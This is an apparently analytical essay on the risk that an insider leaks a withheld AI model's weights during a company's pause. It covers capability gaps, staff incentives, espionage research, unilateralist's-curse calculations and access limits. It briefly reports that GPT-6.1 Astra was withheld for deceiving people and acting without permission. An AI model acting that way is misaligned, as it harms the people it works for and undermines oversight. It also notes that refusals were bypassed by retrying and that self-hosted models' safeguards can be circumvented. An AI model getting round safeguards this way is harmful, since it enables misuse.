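A rival model, such as Kimi K3, can also be close in general ability but far behind in the ability that worries the company. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which models tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. The most capable models became able to run any code in 20 of the 41 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps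 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US models.

These gaps also start from the date a closed model went on sale. A company may have had the model for some time before that, and a withheld model may be better than anything on sale. In that case, rivals are further behind the withheld model than the table suggests, though outsiders cannot tell by how much.

Other closed developers are often much closer. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported October scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis that put Anthropic's Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon level at 53 points. So another American company will often be the first to match a withheld model. That supports the claim that the company loses its lead by pausing, but it does not mean that the public will get the weights, because the competitor will probably keep them and sell access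 through an API.

### A leak would destroy the lead

Suppose the nearest rival is six months behind the withheld model and keeps up its pace. If the company stops all work for two months, its lead shrinks to four months. If someone publishes the weights on the first day, the company loses its whole lead in that model, as it would after a six-month halt. Publication also helps every developer that was a year or more behind.

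A pause can do less harm than this sum suggests. A company that withholds one model while it trains the next loses sales but can keep making progress. OpenAI decided to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra and released a successor about two months later.

A leak would also help rivals build their next models. Amodei argues that distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier. They currently have to distill American models through accounts that the American company can detect and close. With the weights on their own machines, they could produce as much training material as they liked, train the model further, or hand it to their military.

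After a leak, the company would still have its staff, chips and training methods, and could use them to build a new lead. These would also help it recover from a pause, so a dissenter who cites them to justify a leak must also consider them when estimating the harm a pause would do.

Someone who fears losing to China, or to a careless competitor, therefore has strong reasons not to leak. That fear is a reason to resume work, or to pause only until a rival gets close. It could also lead an employee to resign and join a company that has not paused. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies shared much the same concern, that a laboratory slowing down alone would fall too far behind, and asked the US government to support an international effort to set the pace of AI development.

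One version of the futility argument avoids this contradiction. An insider who does not care which company or country leads could reason that everyone will have such a model by spring, so publishing it now does little harm. This reasoning is easy to combine with a belief in open weights, but it depends entirely on the claim that a few months' delay is worth nothing.

### What a few months can buy

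The clearest use of the time is to repair software. UK AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can act before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards. Mythos Preview's launch partners were using the model to look for security flaws. The Firefox experiment shows that even weeks can matter, because a fix protects only people who have installed it.

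A few months would not be long enough to prepare a full defence against biological attacks, but fewer people would have the means to attack during that time. If defence takes years, a dissenter's argument that a short delay is useless supports a longer delay rather than publishing the weights at once.

Delay has no such value if the company wastes it. If managers withhold a model, give defenders no access to it and do no work on the fault that worried them, a six-month pause may leave the world little better prepared. A dissenter is right to complain about this. The obvious answer is to give defenders supervised access, which a company can do without giving them the weights.

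The months also give the developer time to work on the model itself. Equally capable models are not necessarily equally dangerous, because their safeguards and behaviour can differ a great deal. A leaked copy would lack the safeguards that surround a commercial model, and CAISI warns that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its built-in safeguards. UK AISI overcame DeepSeek V4 Pro's occasional refusals by trying again a few times. A withheld model may refuse even less often if the company stopped before finishing its refusal training.

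The premise applies even less well when a company withholds a model for bad behaviour. GPT-6.1 Astra was reportedly withheld because it deceived people and acted without permission more than it should. A rival's equally capable model might not have these faults. If so, the case for releasing Astra would be weaker once the rival's model came out, because people would have a better alternative.

### When the dissenter's case is strongest

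The futility argument is most convincing when somebody has already published an equally capable model. Something close to this happened in the autumn. Willison reported that Artificial Analysis gave Kimi K3.1 Pro 55 points in October, ahead of Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, and behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 at 58. A company withholding a model of that standard purely because of its general ability would have had little left to protect once Moonshot published the weights.

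An insider would then be right to say that the pause had lost most of its purpose. But a leak would also achieve little, because anyone who wanted such a model could legally download Moonshot's. The company should compare the two models on the specific ability that worried it. If the rival's model is as dangerous, the company should either end the pause or explain what it still achieves. With Kimi K3.1 Pro, the comparison might well have supported continuing the pause, since Moonshot had deliberately weakened the model's hacking ability.

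The case for leaking is weaker if the equally capable model belongs to a competitor that keeps it closed. The company has lost its lead and may reasonably decide to end its pause. But criminals can use the competitor's model only through accounts that the competitor can close, whereas a leak would give them access that no one could revoke.

An insider may also believe that a foreign state has secretly built an equal model. This is possible, and Amodei suggests that the most dangerous model may be one trained in secret for the Chinese military, but it is very hard to check from inside an American laboratory. Even if it were true, that state would gain little from a leak, while criminals and other states would gain a lot. The insider would have a good argument for urgently giving the model to people who defend hospitals, banks and power grids, which the company could do without publishing it.

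## Money, careers and grievance during a pause

Some staff will resent a pause because it costs them money and slows their careers, even if they have no strong view about open models or rivals. Those losses give them a reason to leave, and occasionally to take something valuable to a new employer. They are a poor reason to publish a model anonymously, since nobody pays for a file that anyone can download. Grievance is a more worrying motive, because publishing the weights is an effective way to hurt the company.

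### What a pause costs the staff

AI companies often pay engineers and researchers partly in equity, meaning shares or rights to shares. Employees usually earn this equity in instalments over several years and forfeit the rest if they leave. Investors value a company partly on what they expect its next model to earn. If the company withholds that model, its shares may lose value, including those that staff already own and those they have yet to earn.

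Employee shares can be worth large sums. In a lawsuit, Elon Musk's xAI alleged that Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers, had sold about $7 million of them, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025).

Staff whose bonuses depend on a launch also lose them if the launch doesn't happen. Researchers build their reputations on papers and on models that other people have used, and a withheld model may give them neither. Someone who spends half a year away from large training runs may worry about falling behind. Rivals that have not paused are still hiring, and their recruiters will know which company's staff are unhappy.

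The pauses of 2026 were probably too short to do much of this damage, but a six-month pause with no replacement model would be harder on staff.

### A worked example

Suppose an engineer owns $2 million of vested shares, has another $1.2 million due to vest over the next two years, and expects a $100,000 bonus when the new model launches. The company then announces that it will withhold the model for six months. All the figures here are invented, and the example assumes that:

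- the shares fall by 20% and stay there, and the company pays no launch bonus;
- a rival offers the same salary and $1.5 million of its own shares over the same two years;
- an engineer who leaves keeps the vested shares and forfeits the rest;
- a dishonest buyer would pay $500,000 for the weights and keep quiet about it;
- publishing the weights would cut the shares to half their original value, because customers could run the model without paying the company.

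| Engineer's choice | Vested shares | Shares still to vest | Other payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause (for comparison) | $2.0m | $1.2m | $0.1m | $3.3m |
| Stay through the pause | $1.6m | $0.96m | None | $2.56m |
| Resign and join the rival | $1.6m | $1.5m | None | $3.1m |
| Join the rival and secretly sell the weights | $1.6m | $1.5m | $0.5m | $3.6m |
| Publish the weights and never get caught | $1.0m | $0.6m | None | $1.6m |
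| Publish the weights and get caught | $1.0m | None | None | $1.0m, less legal costs |

The pause costs the engineer $740,000, of which they can lawfully recover $540,000 by resigning. Selling the weights pays best if nobody finds out, but it risks prison. Publishing them costs the engineer a further $960,000, even if nobody learns who did it.

The result does not depend much on how far the shares fall after a leak. Suppose the leak forced the company to launch the model officially and pay the bonus after all. The engineer would still lose money if the leak made the shares, already down 20%, fall by more than about another 3% of their original value.

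Whether equity discourages leaks depends largely on who holds shares. A contractor or a cloud provider's employee may own none, and so would lose nothing if the share price fell. The person who leaked Mistral's Miqu model worked for a customer and probably had no financial stake in Mistral. Equity therefore discourages leaks mainly among the developer's own staff, and a company that relies on it should also consider outsiders with access to the weights.

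An insider could also bet against the company's shares before leaking the model, or demand a ransom and publish the model if the company refused to pay. The bet works only if the shares are publicly traded, and it leaves a record. Both schemes are crimes that need a lot of planning, and neither has much to do with a pause.

### Linwei Ding: theft for a new career

The best-documented recent theft by an AI company's employee fits the pattern in the table, though it did not happen during a pause. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. He began looking for jobs in China in May 2022, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*.

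Ding started copying Google's confidential files at about the same time. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* summarises the evidence from his trial. By April 2023 he had uploaded more than 2,000 pages to his personal cloud account. During that period he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, then began founding his own. He told potential investors that he could adapt Google's technology to make an AI supercomputer. In December 2023 he downloaded the files to his own computer and resigned less than two weeks later.

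The trade secrets concerned the chips, networking and software Google uses to train and run large models, and did not include a model's weights. Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reported that Ding's lawyer told the jury Ding had never used the files, passed them on or tried to sell them.

In January 2026 the jury convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires that the thief knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government. The judge threw out the espionage convictions in August but left the trade secret convictions in place, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the ruling, in which the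 judge found no indication that Ding meant to give the secrets to anyone in China's government.

Each trade-secret count carried up to ten years in prison. On September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to one year minus a day, plus two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing. The US State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

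Ding had no reason to publish the files, because they could help his company only if its competitors did not have them. He finished uploading them to his own account about eight months before he resigned, so a departure check covering his last few weeks might have caught the final download but would have come too late to keep the files out of his account.

### xAI and OpenAI: a disputed departure

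The facts of xAI's dispute with Li are less settled. In a civil complaint filed in August 2025, xAI alleges that Li stole secrets about its chatbot, Grok, to take to OpenAI, and quit three days after selling the shares. xAI also alleges that Li admitted the theft in writing with a criminal lawyer present.

Li was one of several people to leave. Courthouse News reported that eight engineers and executives quit xAI in quick succession that summer, nearly all of them for OpenAI. xAI also sued OpenAI, accusing it of poaching staff to obtain confidential information.

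Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) reported that Judge Rita Lin dismissed that suit in February 2026 because xAI had pointed to eight departures but no misconduct by OpenAI. In June Lin dismissed a revised version for good. According to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to disclose anything, or that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have done so. The rulings did not decide xAI's separate case against Li.

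A company that pauses for six months should expect departures like these, and most of them will be lawful. Staff may threaten to leave together, as OpenAI's did in November 2023. Managers who suspect everyone who joins a rival of theft will usually be wrong and will give the people who stay a new reason to be angry.

### What motivated American spies

Two cases are too few to show how common each motive is. Research on espionage offers a much larger sample, though spies are only a related case. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 Americans who had committed espionage-related offences since 1947. It was written for a US Defense Department centre that researches personnel security. Researchers used published sources to identify each person's main motive.

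| Main motive | Began 1947–1979 (68 people) | Began 1980–1989 (74 people) | Began 1990–2015 (67 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 | 47 | 25 |
| Divided loyalties | 15 | 13 | 24 |
| Disgruntlement | 12 | 5 | 10 |
| Ingratiation (wanting to please someone) | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Coercion, thrills or recognition | 6 | 2 | 1 |

"Divided loyalties" means putting another country or cause before the United States. This is the category closest to leaking on principle, but it also includes people who spied for a country they felt attached to. Since 1990 it has been almost as common a motive as money. Disgruntlement means feeling betrayed, disappointed or resentful, usually about treatment at work.

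Motives were often mixed. Disgruntlement played some part for 59 of the 209 people, but it was the main motive for 27 and the only motive for 11, so an angry employee usually had another reason to act. During a pause, that reason could easily be a belief in open weights. Recognition or ego was the main motive for only two people but contributed in 27 cases, 18 of them since 1990.

People can also want money as proof that they have succeeded. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who became a millionaire by spying, later said he did it for the money because it showed he was "not a failure". An engineer whose best work sits unused on a server might feel like a failure too, and a pay rise alone may not help.

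Spying seldom paid well. Of the 50 people in the most recent group whose payments are known, 34 received nothing. Across all three periods, about half of the unpaid spies were caught before they could hand anything over. Only about a quarter of the unpaid acted out of ideology or divided loyalties and did not seek payment.

Herbig could not include unidentified spies, and the study does not compare the 209 with colleagues who had the same access and stayed loyal. Someone who gets caught also has reason to give a flattering account of their motives. Most importantly, most of these people passed secrets to a foreign government, which makes them closer to thieves than to leakers. Only a small minority leaked to the press or the public. The study is good evidence that insiders betray employers for money when there is a buyer, but weak evidence about people who would give a model away.

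### How a grievance can lead to a hostile act

Many people lose money or get passed over at work, and hardly any of them harm their employer. Shaw and Sellers, in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, tried to explain what is different about those who do. Their article appeared in 2015 in *Studies in Intelligence*, a CIA journal. It describes a "critical path" with four stages, which tend to come in this order:

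1. **Predisposition.** The person already has a vulnerability, such as a drinking problem, trouble getting on with others, a history of breaking rules, or ties to a hostile group.
2. **Stress.** Something goes wrong at home, at work or with money.
3. **Concerning behaviour.** The person starts to break policies, quarrel with colleagues or ignore security rules.
4. **Poor organisational response.** Managers ignore the behaviour, investigate it badly, or react so harshly that they make things worse.

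The risk grows as these accumulate, but support from managers or other good influences can take a person off the path at any stage. The model has become popular with practitioners. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, reports that discussions of insider risk have often drawn on it since 2015.

Some of the evidence comes from a database kept by the US Defense Intelligence Agency and CERT, a cybersecurity group at Carnegie Mellon University. In an unpublished 2010 analysis of the database, 78% of insiders had suffered at least one bad event at work before they first contacted a foreign government, and 92% had suffered one before they handed over restricted information. A poor performance review or a quarrel with a colleague was enough to count.

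A manager cannot use these figures to identify who might leak. Most loyal employees have probably had a bad review or a quarrel at some point, and Shaw and Sellers give no figure for them in their report of the analysis. A pause makes the problem worse because everyone on the project suffers the same setback at once. If 1,000 people lose their bonuses on the same day, a manager cannot use that loss to work out which of them might leak.

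The first stage may also be a poor fit for a leak on principle. Shaw and Sellers write that normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts. That may hold for most spies and saboteurs, but a sincere believer in open models could be sober, popular and careful about rules until the day of the leak. Vetting would probably miss such a person. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) recommends vetting for access to sensitive AI capabilities. This may well help against thieves, but a check at hiring cannot reveal how someone will feel about a pause three years later.

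Shaw and Sellers caution that nobody has firmly shown they can predict who will harm an organisation, and that very few employees ever show all of the model's four factors.

The last stage is the most useful to a company running a pause, because the company controls it. Shaw and Sellers describe a chief information officer who lost his job for spying on executives' messages. Several years later he hacked the company, and he said afterwards that his motive was the rude and humiliating way security staff had treated him. They also cite a study in which dismissed employees carried out more than 80% of the sabotage of computer systems in critical infrastructure.

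Managers can also be too passive. Chelsea Manning, a US Army soldier, gave a huge number of classified files to WikiLeaks in 2010. According to Shaw and Sellers, the Army had ignored a supervisor's recommendation to discharge her and psychological advice against deploying her. It later took away her weapon but left her access to classified systems in place. Of the cases in their article, this is the closest to a leak of model weights, since the files went to the public and nobody paid for them.

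### What a company can offer, and what it costs

There seems to be no published evidence on how well pay or new work keeps staff loyal during an AI pause, so the case for the following measures rests on the incentives described above.

The simplest option is to replace launch bonuses with retention pay, which an employee earns by staying until a fixed date whether or not the model comes out. If 200 people on the paused project are in the same position as the engineer in the example, replacing their lost bonuses would cost $20 million, while matching the rival's offer in full would cost $108 million, or $540,000 each. Replacing the bonuses also helps the pause itself, because a launch bonus gives everyone who earns one, including managers, a reason to want the tests to come out well.

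Retention pay can keep an angry person in a job with access to the weights when it would be safer if they left. The company should therefore decide who needs access separately from who gets retention pay. It should also offer the pay widely, because paying only the people who can reach the weights would reveal who they are to the rest of the staff, and soon to outsiders.

Letting staff sell shares has more mixed effects. If the company arranges for the engineer to sell half of the vested shares at the pre-pause price, the engineer avoids a $200,000 loss. But the engineer then has less to lose from a leak, which would cost a further $660,000 instead of $960,000. Cash also makes it easier to quit, and by xAI's account Li left three days after selling. Letting staff sell a limited portion of their shares would ease their money worries and still leave them with a stake in the company.

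Useful work probably matters as much as money to people who joined to build things. Some can move to other products, and others can work on the fault that stopped the release. OpenAI put safety and alignment work on Astra first, which gave at least some people useful work. Repair work is attractive because it could end the pause, but it requires access to the withheld model, so a manager should not offer it to a furious colleague just to cheer them up. Staff will quickly notice invented work, and it may offend them more than having nothing to do.

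Researchers also need a record of their work from the months lost to the pause. The company can circulate their results internally under their names, let outside testers read them, and agree on a date to reconsider publication. It can also let people state on a CV that they led part of an unreleased model's training. This is easy to do, but recruiters and foreign intelligence services could use the CVs to decide whom to approach, and a paper may contain methods that help rivals catch up. Agreeing in advance on what each person may say would reduce both problems.

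Some people will leave anyway, and the company should make that easy. It can end their access to the weights as soon as they resign, pay them through their notice period, let them keep their vested shares, and have a manager they know explain what will happen. Three months' paid notice for someone on $400,000 a year costs $100,000. The company also loses their help handing over the work, which could slow repairs to the model.

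Anyone who expects to lose access on the day they resign can copy the files first, as Ding did months ahead. Cutting off access that day therefore works best when few people can copy the weights. It also has to apply to everyone who resigns, whatever they think of the pause, so that nobody can reasonably see it as punishment for disagreeing.

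## Estimating the risk when one dissenter is enough

The number of people who can copy the weights matters because any one of them can end the pause alone. If 999 of 1,000 insiders think publishing a model would be a disaster, but the last one disagrees strongly enough to act, the model leaks. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem and gave it a simple mathematical form in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. With one addition, their mathematics shows how the risk of a leak depends on the number of insiders and how reluctant each is to act. It can't be used to forecast that risk, because nobody has measured its inputs.

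### How the unilateralist's curse works

Suppose several people can each take an action that affects everyone, and all of them want what is best for everyone. None of them knows how good or bad the action would be, so each estimates its value and acts if the estimate is positive. If the action is harmful, it will still happen if even one person overestimates its value enough to think it is good. This becomes more likely as the number of people grows.

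Something similar happens at auctions, where the winner tends to overpay because the highest bid usually comes from whoever most overestimated the item. The outcome in these situations depends on the highest guess, which gets further from the truth as more people guess, even though the average of their independent guesses tends to get closer.

Nobody has to be selfish or reckless for this to happen. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who realised in 1939 that uranium could produce an explosion of unprecedented power. He vowed to tell no one, but when war broke out he decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb, after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. An insider who leaked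 a model because they thought a rival was about to catch up would also be relying on a guess about a rival's progress.

The argument assumes that people share a goal, judge independently, and are as likely to guess too low as too high. It also assumes that the action has the same value whoever takes it. For a withheld model, this last assumption holds only if insiders estimate the value of a leak rather than an official release, which might do good even if a leak would do harm.

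### The number of insiders and the barrier to acting

In the original model, people act whenever their estimate is above zero. A real insider also has reasons to hold back, such as fear of punishment, loyalty to colleagues, or respect for the decision. These reasons form a barrier, c, which the estimate has to exceed before the person leaks. If N insiders each estimate the true value V with an independent error of typical size σ, the chance of a leak is:

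1 − Φ((c − V)/σ)^N

Errors here follow the normal distribution, or bell curve. Φ(z) is the share of the curve that lies below a point z standard deviations above its middle. Φ((c − V)/σ) is therefore the chance that one insider's estimate stays below the barrier. Raising this chance to the power N gives the chance that all N estimates stay below the barrier, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance that at least one does not.

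Suppose that publishing the model would do harm, with V = −1, and that σ = 1. With no barrier (c = 0), each person has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking that publication would do good. A group of five would then publish the model 58% of the time.

Now suppose c = 2, so that insiders leak only if they think publication would do at least twice as much good as the harm it would really do. Each insider's chance of leaking falls to about 1 in 740, but a large company may have many insiders. In the table, V is still −1 and σ is still 1.

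| Insiders (N) | Barrier (c) | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 74% |
| 100 | 2 | 13% |
| 100 | 1.5 | 46% |
| 100 | 1 | 90% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 3% |

Cutting the number of insiders from 1,000 to 100 reduces the risk from 74% to 13% if nothing else changes. But suppose the company handles the cut so badly that the people who keep their access become resentful. If their barrier falls to 1.5, the risk is 46%, and most of the benefit is lost. If it falls to 1, the risk is 90%, which is higher than before the cut. At a barrier of about 1.2, the risk is the same as before the cut.

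These figures show how the number of insiders trades off against the barrier. They don't estimate the risk at any actual company, since the values of V, σ and c are invented. But a company that counts only the people with access ignores the barrier, which can matter more. In the table, raising the barrier from 2 to 3 for all 1,000 insiders lowers the risk more than removing 900 of them.

Cutting access could also make a leak harder. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 people, including AI researchers, doctors and elected policymakers. Some experiments used imagined scenarios, and others were games played by members of the public. According to *Unilateralist*, Baldava's computer replication of one of the games, a reward was in one of two boxes, and each player received a private clue of known reliability. The group would open the first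 box unless at least one player chose to impose the second on everyone.

Participants acted too often, tending to do so when their own information made the action look only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might know more. But they also disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, which made them less prone to this mistake when few people could act and they knew the stakes were high. So a small group of insiders may become more careful if their company tells them plainly that each of them could cause a catastrophe. If that raised the barrier to 2.5, the risk with 100 insiders would be 2%. This evidence is only suggestive, because none of the participants was deciding whether to leak a real model.

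### Differences between insiders, and changes over time

An average barrier can mislead, because the people with the lowest barriers account for most of the risk. Suppose 980 of 1,000 insiders have a barrier of 3, while the other 20 are furious about how the company has treated them and have a barrier of 1. The risk is 39%, compared with 3% if everyone had a barrier of 3. A staff survey that reported only the average would show almost no difference.

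The risk is also highest when the decision to withhold the model is close. With 100 insiders and a barrier of 2, it rises from 13% to 46% if V moves from −1 to −0.5. This could easily happen during a pause, because a leak does less extra harm once rivals have published something similar. The company's risk estimate therefore needs updating whenever a rival releases a strong model, even if its own staff and security have not changed.

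The formula treats the pause as one decision, but insiders can change their minds at any time. If 100 insiders formed completely new opinions every month, a 13% risk would grow to 56% over six months. Most people's opinions don't change that much, so the true increase would be smaller. Still, a long pause gives people more chances to decide it is wrong.

### Colleagues who make the same mistake

Insiders at one company read the same test results, talk at lunch and follow the same people online, so their errors are not independent. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed* points out that the usual analysis does not hold in that case.

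If half of the variance in the insiders' errors comes from something they all share, such as a persuasive internal memo, the risk for 1,000 insiders with a barrier of 2 is about 17% instead of 74%, because 1,000 people with similar opinions are less likely to include an extreme outlier. Cutting the number of insiders to 100 reduces the risk to about 6%. The cut is still worthwhile, but it removes about two-thirds of the risk, compared with more than four-fifths when the insiders' errors are independent.

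Shared errors also concentrate most of the remaining risk in occasions when the error is large and many insiders want to publish at once. A company could go months with no sign of trouble and then face dozens of potential leakers in the same week, perhaps after a rival's release or a badly handled dismissal.

The risk might also depend on whether one person can copy the weights alone. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay about people who campaign on behalf of AI systems that may have minds, extends the curse to actions that need two people. In the original example with independent errors, the chance that 100 insiders include at least two willing to leak is less than 1%, and those two would also have to find each other. With 1,000 insiders, the chance is 39%. Shared errors make such a pair more likely, so requiring two people is less effective when discontent is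 widespread.

### Insiders who want different things

The curse concerns people who share a goal but disagree about the facts. But some disagreements during a pause are about values. One insider may care far more than others about freedom of information, or far less about harm to strangers, and leaking for that reason is not necessarily a mistake by their own standards.

Whether the insider disagrees because of a factual error or different values hardly affects the company's calculation, since the formula works for any spread of opinions. But it does affect what might change the insider's mind, because better evidence can correct a factual error but may not settle a disagreement over values.

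### How rarely insiders act

Most people who disagree with their employer do nothing drastic about it. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, provides a rough check on the example's figures. Grimes modelled how long a secret can last when any one of the people who know it can expose it, then estimated the rate of exposure from three secrets that did come out:

| Secret | People who might have known (upper estimate) | Years until exposure | Lowest plausible rate, per million people a year |
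|---|---|---|---|
| Internet surveillance by the US National Security Agency | 30,000 | 6 | 4 |
| The Tuskegee study, which left men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4 |
| Unsound forensic work at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 |

At those rates, a secret known to 1,000 people would have a 0.4% to 20% chance of coming out within a year. In the worked example, a barrier of 2 corresponds to about 1,350 leakers per million, more than five times the highest rate in the table. That suggests most employees have a barrier higher than 2.

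The comparison is loose, though. Grimes deliberately overstated the number of people who knew each secret, which makes the rates too low. The FBI figure, for instance, covers the bureau's forensic staff, though only 28 agents did the hair analysis at the centre of the scandal. But he chose only secrets that came out, which makes the rates too high. And in all three cases people exposed wrongdoing, which many would find easier to justify than publishing a dangerous model.

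Grimes also considered what happens when the people who know a secret are quickly removed. The simplest version of the model assumes that removing them does not affect the others' chance of exposing the secret, but Grimes warns that this may not be true in practice. The worked example shows how badly a company could misjudge the risk of a leak by making this assumption.

### Three ways to lift the curse

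Bostrom and colleagues argue that people in this position should reduce their likelihood of acting alone by enough to cancel the bias towards action. They propose three ways to do this.

The simplest way to lower the risk is to share evidence and discuss it. In the formula, this reduces σ, and even a modest reduction has a large effect. With 1,000 insiders and a barrier of 2, the risk falls from 74% to 8% if σ falls from 1 to 0.8. Secrecy can increase σ, because people who cannot see the evidence have to guess. Some people will still disagree after a full briefing. Some details may also be too dangerous to circulate, but a company can usually explain what a model did in tests without explaining how to repeat it.

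An insider can also adjust their estimate of a leak's value to account for being the outlier. Leaking makes a difference only if everyone else with the same opportunity declines, and their declining usually means that the insider is too optimistic. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious people should be when an action is as likely to be good as bad and their errors are as large as the typical differences in its value. If two people could act, each should do so only if their estimate is more than 0.54 standard deviations above zero. With four people, the threshold rises to 1.

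*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* shows that perfectly rational people would make this correction without being told. In its example, 15 people each decide whether to publish a risky paper, and each has a 75% chance of judging it correctly. A rational person with a favourable impression would publish only about 15% of the time. If the paper is harmful, the chance that somebody publishes it is then about 43%, compared with 99% if everyone follows their own impression. A majority vote would be wrong less than 2% of the time, so asking colleagues works much better than even ideal reasoning in private.

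Real insiders' colleagues may be keeping quiet out of fear, not because they think the pause is right, so an insider might reasonably give their silence less weight than a free choice. The company can help by surveying staff confidentially and publishing the totals, so that a dissenter can find out how unusual their opinion is.

The last remedy is to let someone else decide. An insider can still believe the pause is wrong but defer to the law, a vote or an established institution on whether to act. Bostrom and colleagues call this "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would remove the unilateralist's curse, because it leaves one chance of error instead of many. Where no vote is possible, people can imagine one and act only if they think a majority would agree.

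In an encouraging precedent, a large group of American microbiologists agreed in mid-1974 to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety together. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where they broadly agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. But the scientists had imposed the pause on themselves and could expect it to end with a joint decision, and staff at an AI company may have neither advantage.

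### The objection that the pause is unilateral too

A dissenter may object that this also applies to the handful of executives who decided to withhold the model. They didn't ask the public or most of the staff, and they could be wrong too.

Bostrom and colleagues point out that the unilateralist's curse works in reverse when any one person can block an action. Suppose that releasing a model would do good (V = 1) and that any one of five reviewers can veto it. With σ = 1, there is a 58% chance that at least one of them will wrongly object. If release depends on a majority vote instead, the chance that they will wrongly block it is only about 3%. A company that lets every reviewer veto a release will therefore withhold some models that it should have released, and its staff will be right to complain about those decisions.

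If one executive makes the decision, the unilateralist's curse doesn't favor either release or withholding, but nothing protects the company from that person's mistakes or bias. To reduce that risk, more people should review the decision, preferably including some outsiders. Letting any one of 1,000 insiders overrule it would replace a process that sometimes fails with one that nearly always releases the model.

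A company that withholds its own model does not stop anyone else from building or releasing one. It can also end a pause later, but it cannot undo a leak. If both sides might be wrong, withholding the model is safer because that decision can still be changed.

The dissenter could reply that the public had no vote on either decision. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether a vote should include only the people able to act or everyone the action would affect. Releasing a dangerous model would affect a huge number of people. That is a good reason for governments to have a say in pauses, but an even stronger reason against letting one anonymous employee decide.

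### When the lone dissenter is right

Sometimes the group is wrong to withhold a model, and *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) explains one way this could happen. Withholding delays only people who cannot get similar abilities elsewhere. If sophisticated attackers find substitutes sooner than the many organisations that have to defend themselves, a pause can hold back defenders more than attackers. The paper stresses that this does not make release the better choice, because release also helps opportunistic criminals and may cause irreversible losses. It also compares other options, including giving defenders a head start before public release.

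Many dissenters have turned out to be right. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, another forum post, lists several, including Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor whose colleagues rejected his evidence that handwashing saved lives. It argues that people already face strong pressure to conform, so warnings about acting alone mostly hold back progress. Bostrom and colleagues partly concede the point when they discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who gave the press the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Most of his colleagues with access would presumably have voted against the leak, but a wider vote that included the public might have favored it.

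They add that we may remember the successes better than the failures. The successes also differ from a leak of weights because neither Semmelweis nor Ellsberg handed strangers a tool for attacking others. Semmelweis offered doctors a practice they could test and abandon, and Ellsberg gave people information about their government. The forum post itself accepts that sharing weapons technology calls for particular caution.

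Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, separates these cases by whether later checks can catch a mistake. A researcher who puts forward a promising malaria drug despite possible side effects does little harm, because later trials can catch the problem. Society can let individuals act on bold hunches when it has such checks. The curse is most serious where there are none, which Armstrong expects with rare disasters, weak regulation and new technologies. He gave future AI as an example of all three. A leaked model, unlike the drug, would not have to pass further trials before people could use it.

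Suppose that wrongly leaking a model would do ten times as much harm as wrongly withholding it until the pause ends. A dissenter would then need to be more than 91% confident that publication would do good for a leak to have a positive expected value. If wrongly leaking it would do 100 times as much harm, they would need to be more than 99% confident. They would need to be that confident even after considering that everyone else with access had looked at the same model and not leaked it.

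## Deciding who keeps access to the weights

Most people at an AI company can do their jobs without being able to copy a model's weights, so a company that starts a pause can quickly cut the number of people able to end it by leaking them. It needs to find every copy of the model, list who can reach each one, decide who needs access during the pause, revoke everyone else's, and require two people for any further copying. This is hard because the researchers who study the model's faults need closer access than almost anyone, and staff who lose access may feel accused.

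### Finding the copies

A finished model rarely exists as a single set of files. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, covers five places that need protection: training systems, research systems, servers for the developer's own staff, servers for customers, and other organisations' premises. Where security is basic, researchers may also have made copies that nobody tracks. Backups, checkpoints and compressed versions also need protection, as does the base model, which holds most of the finished model's abilities.

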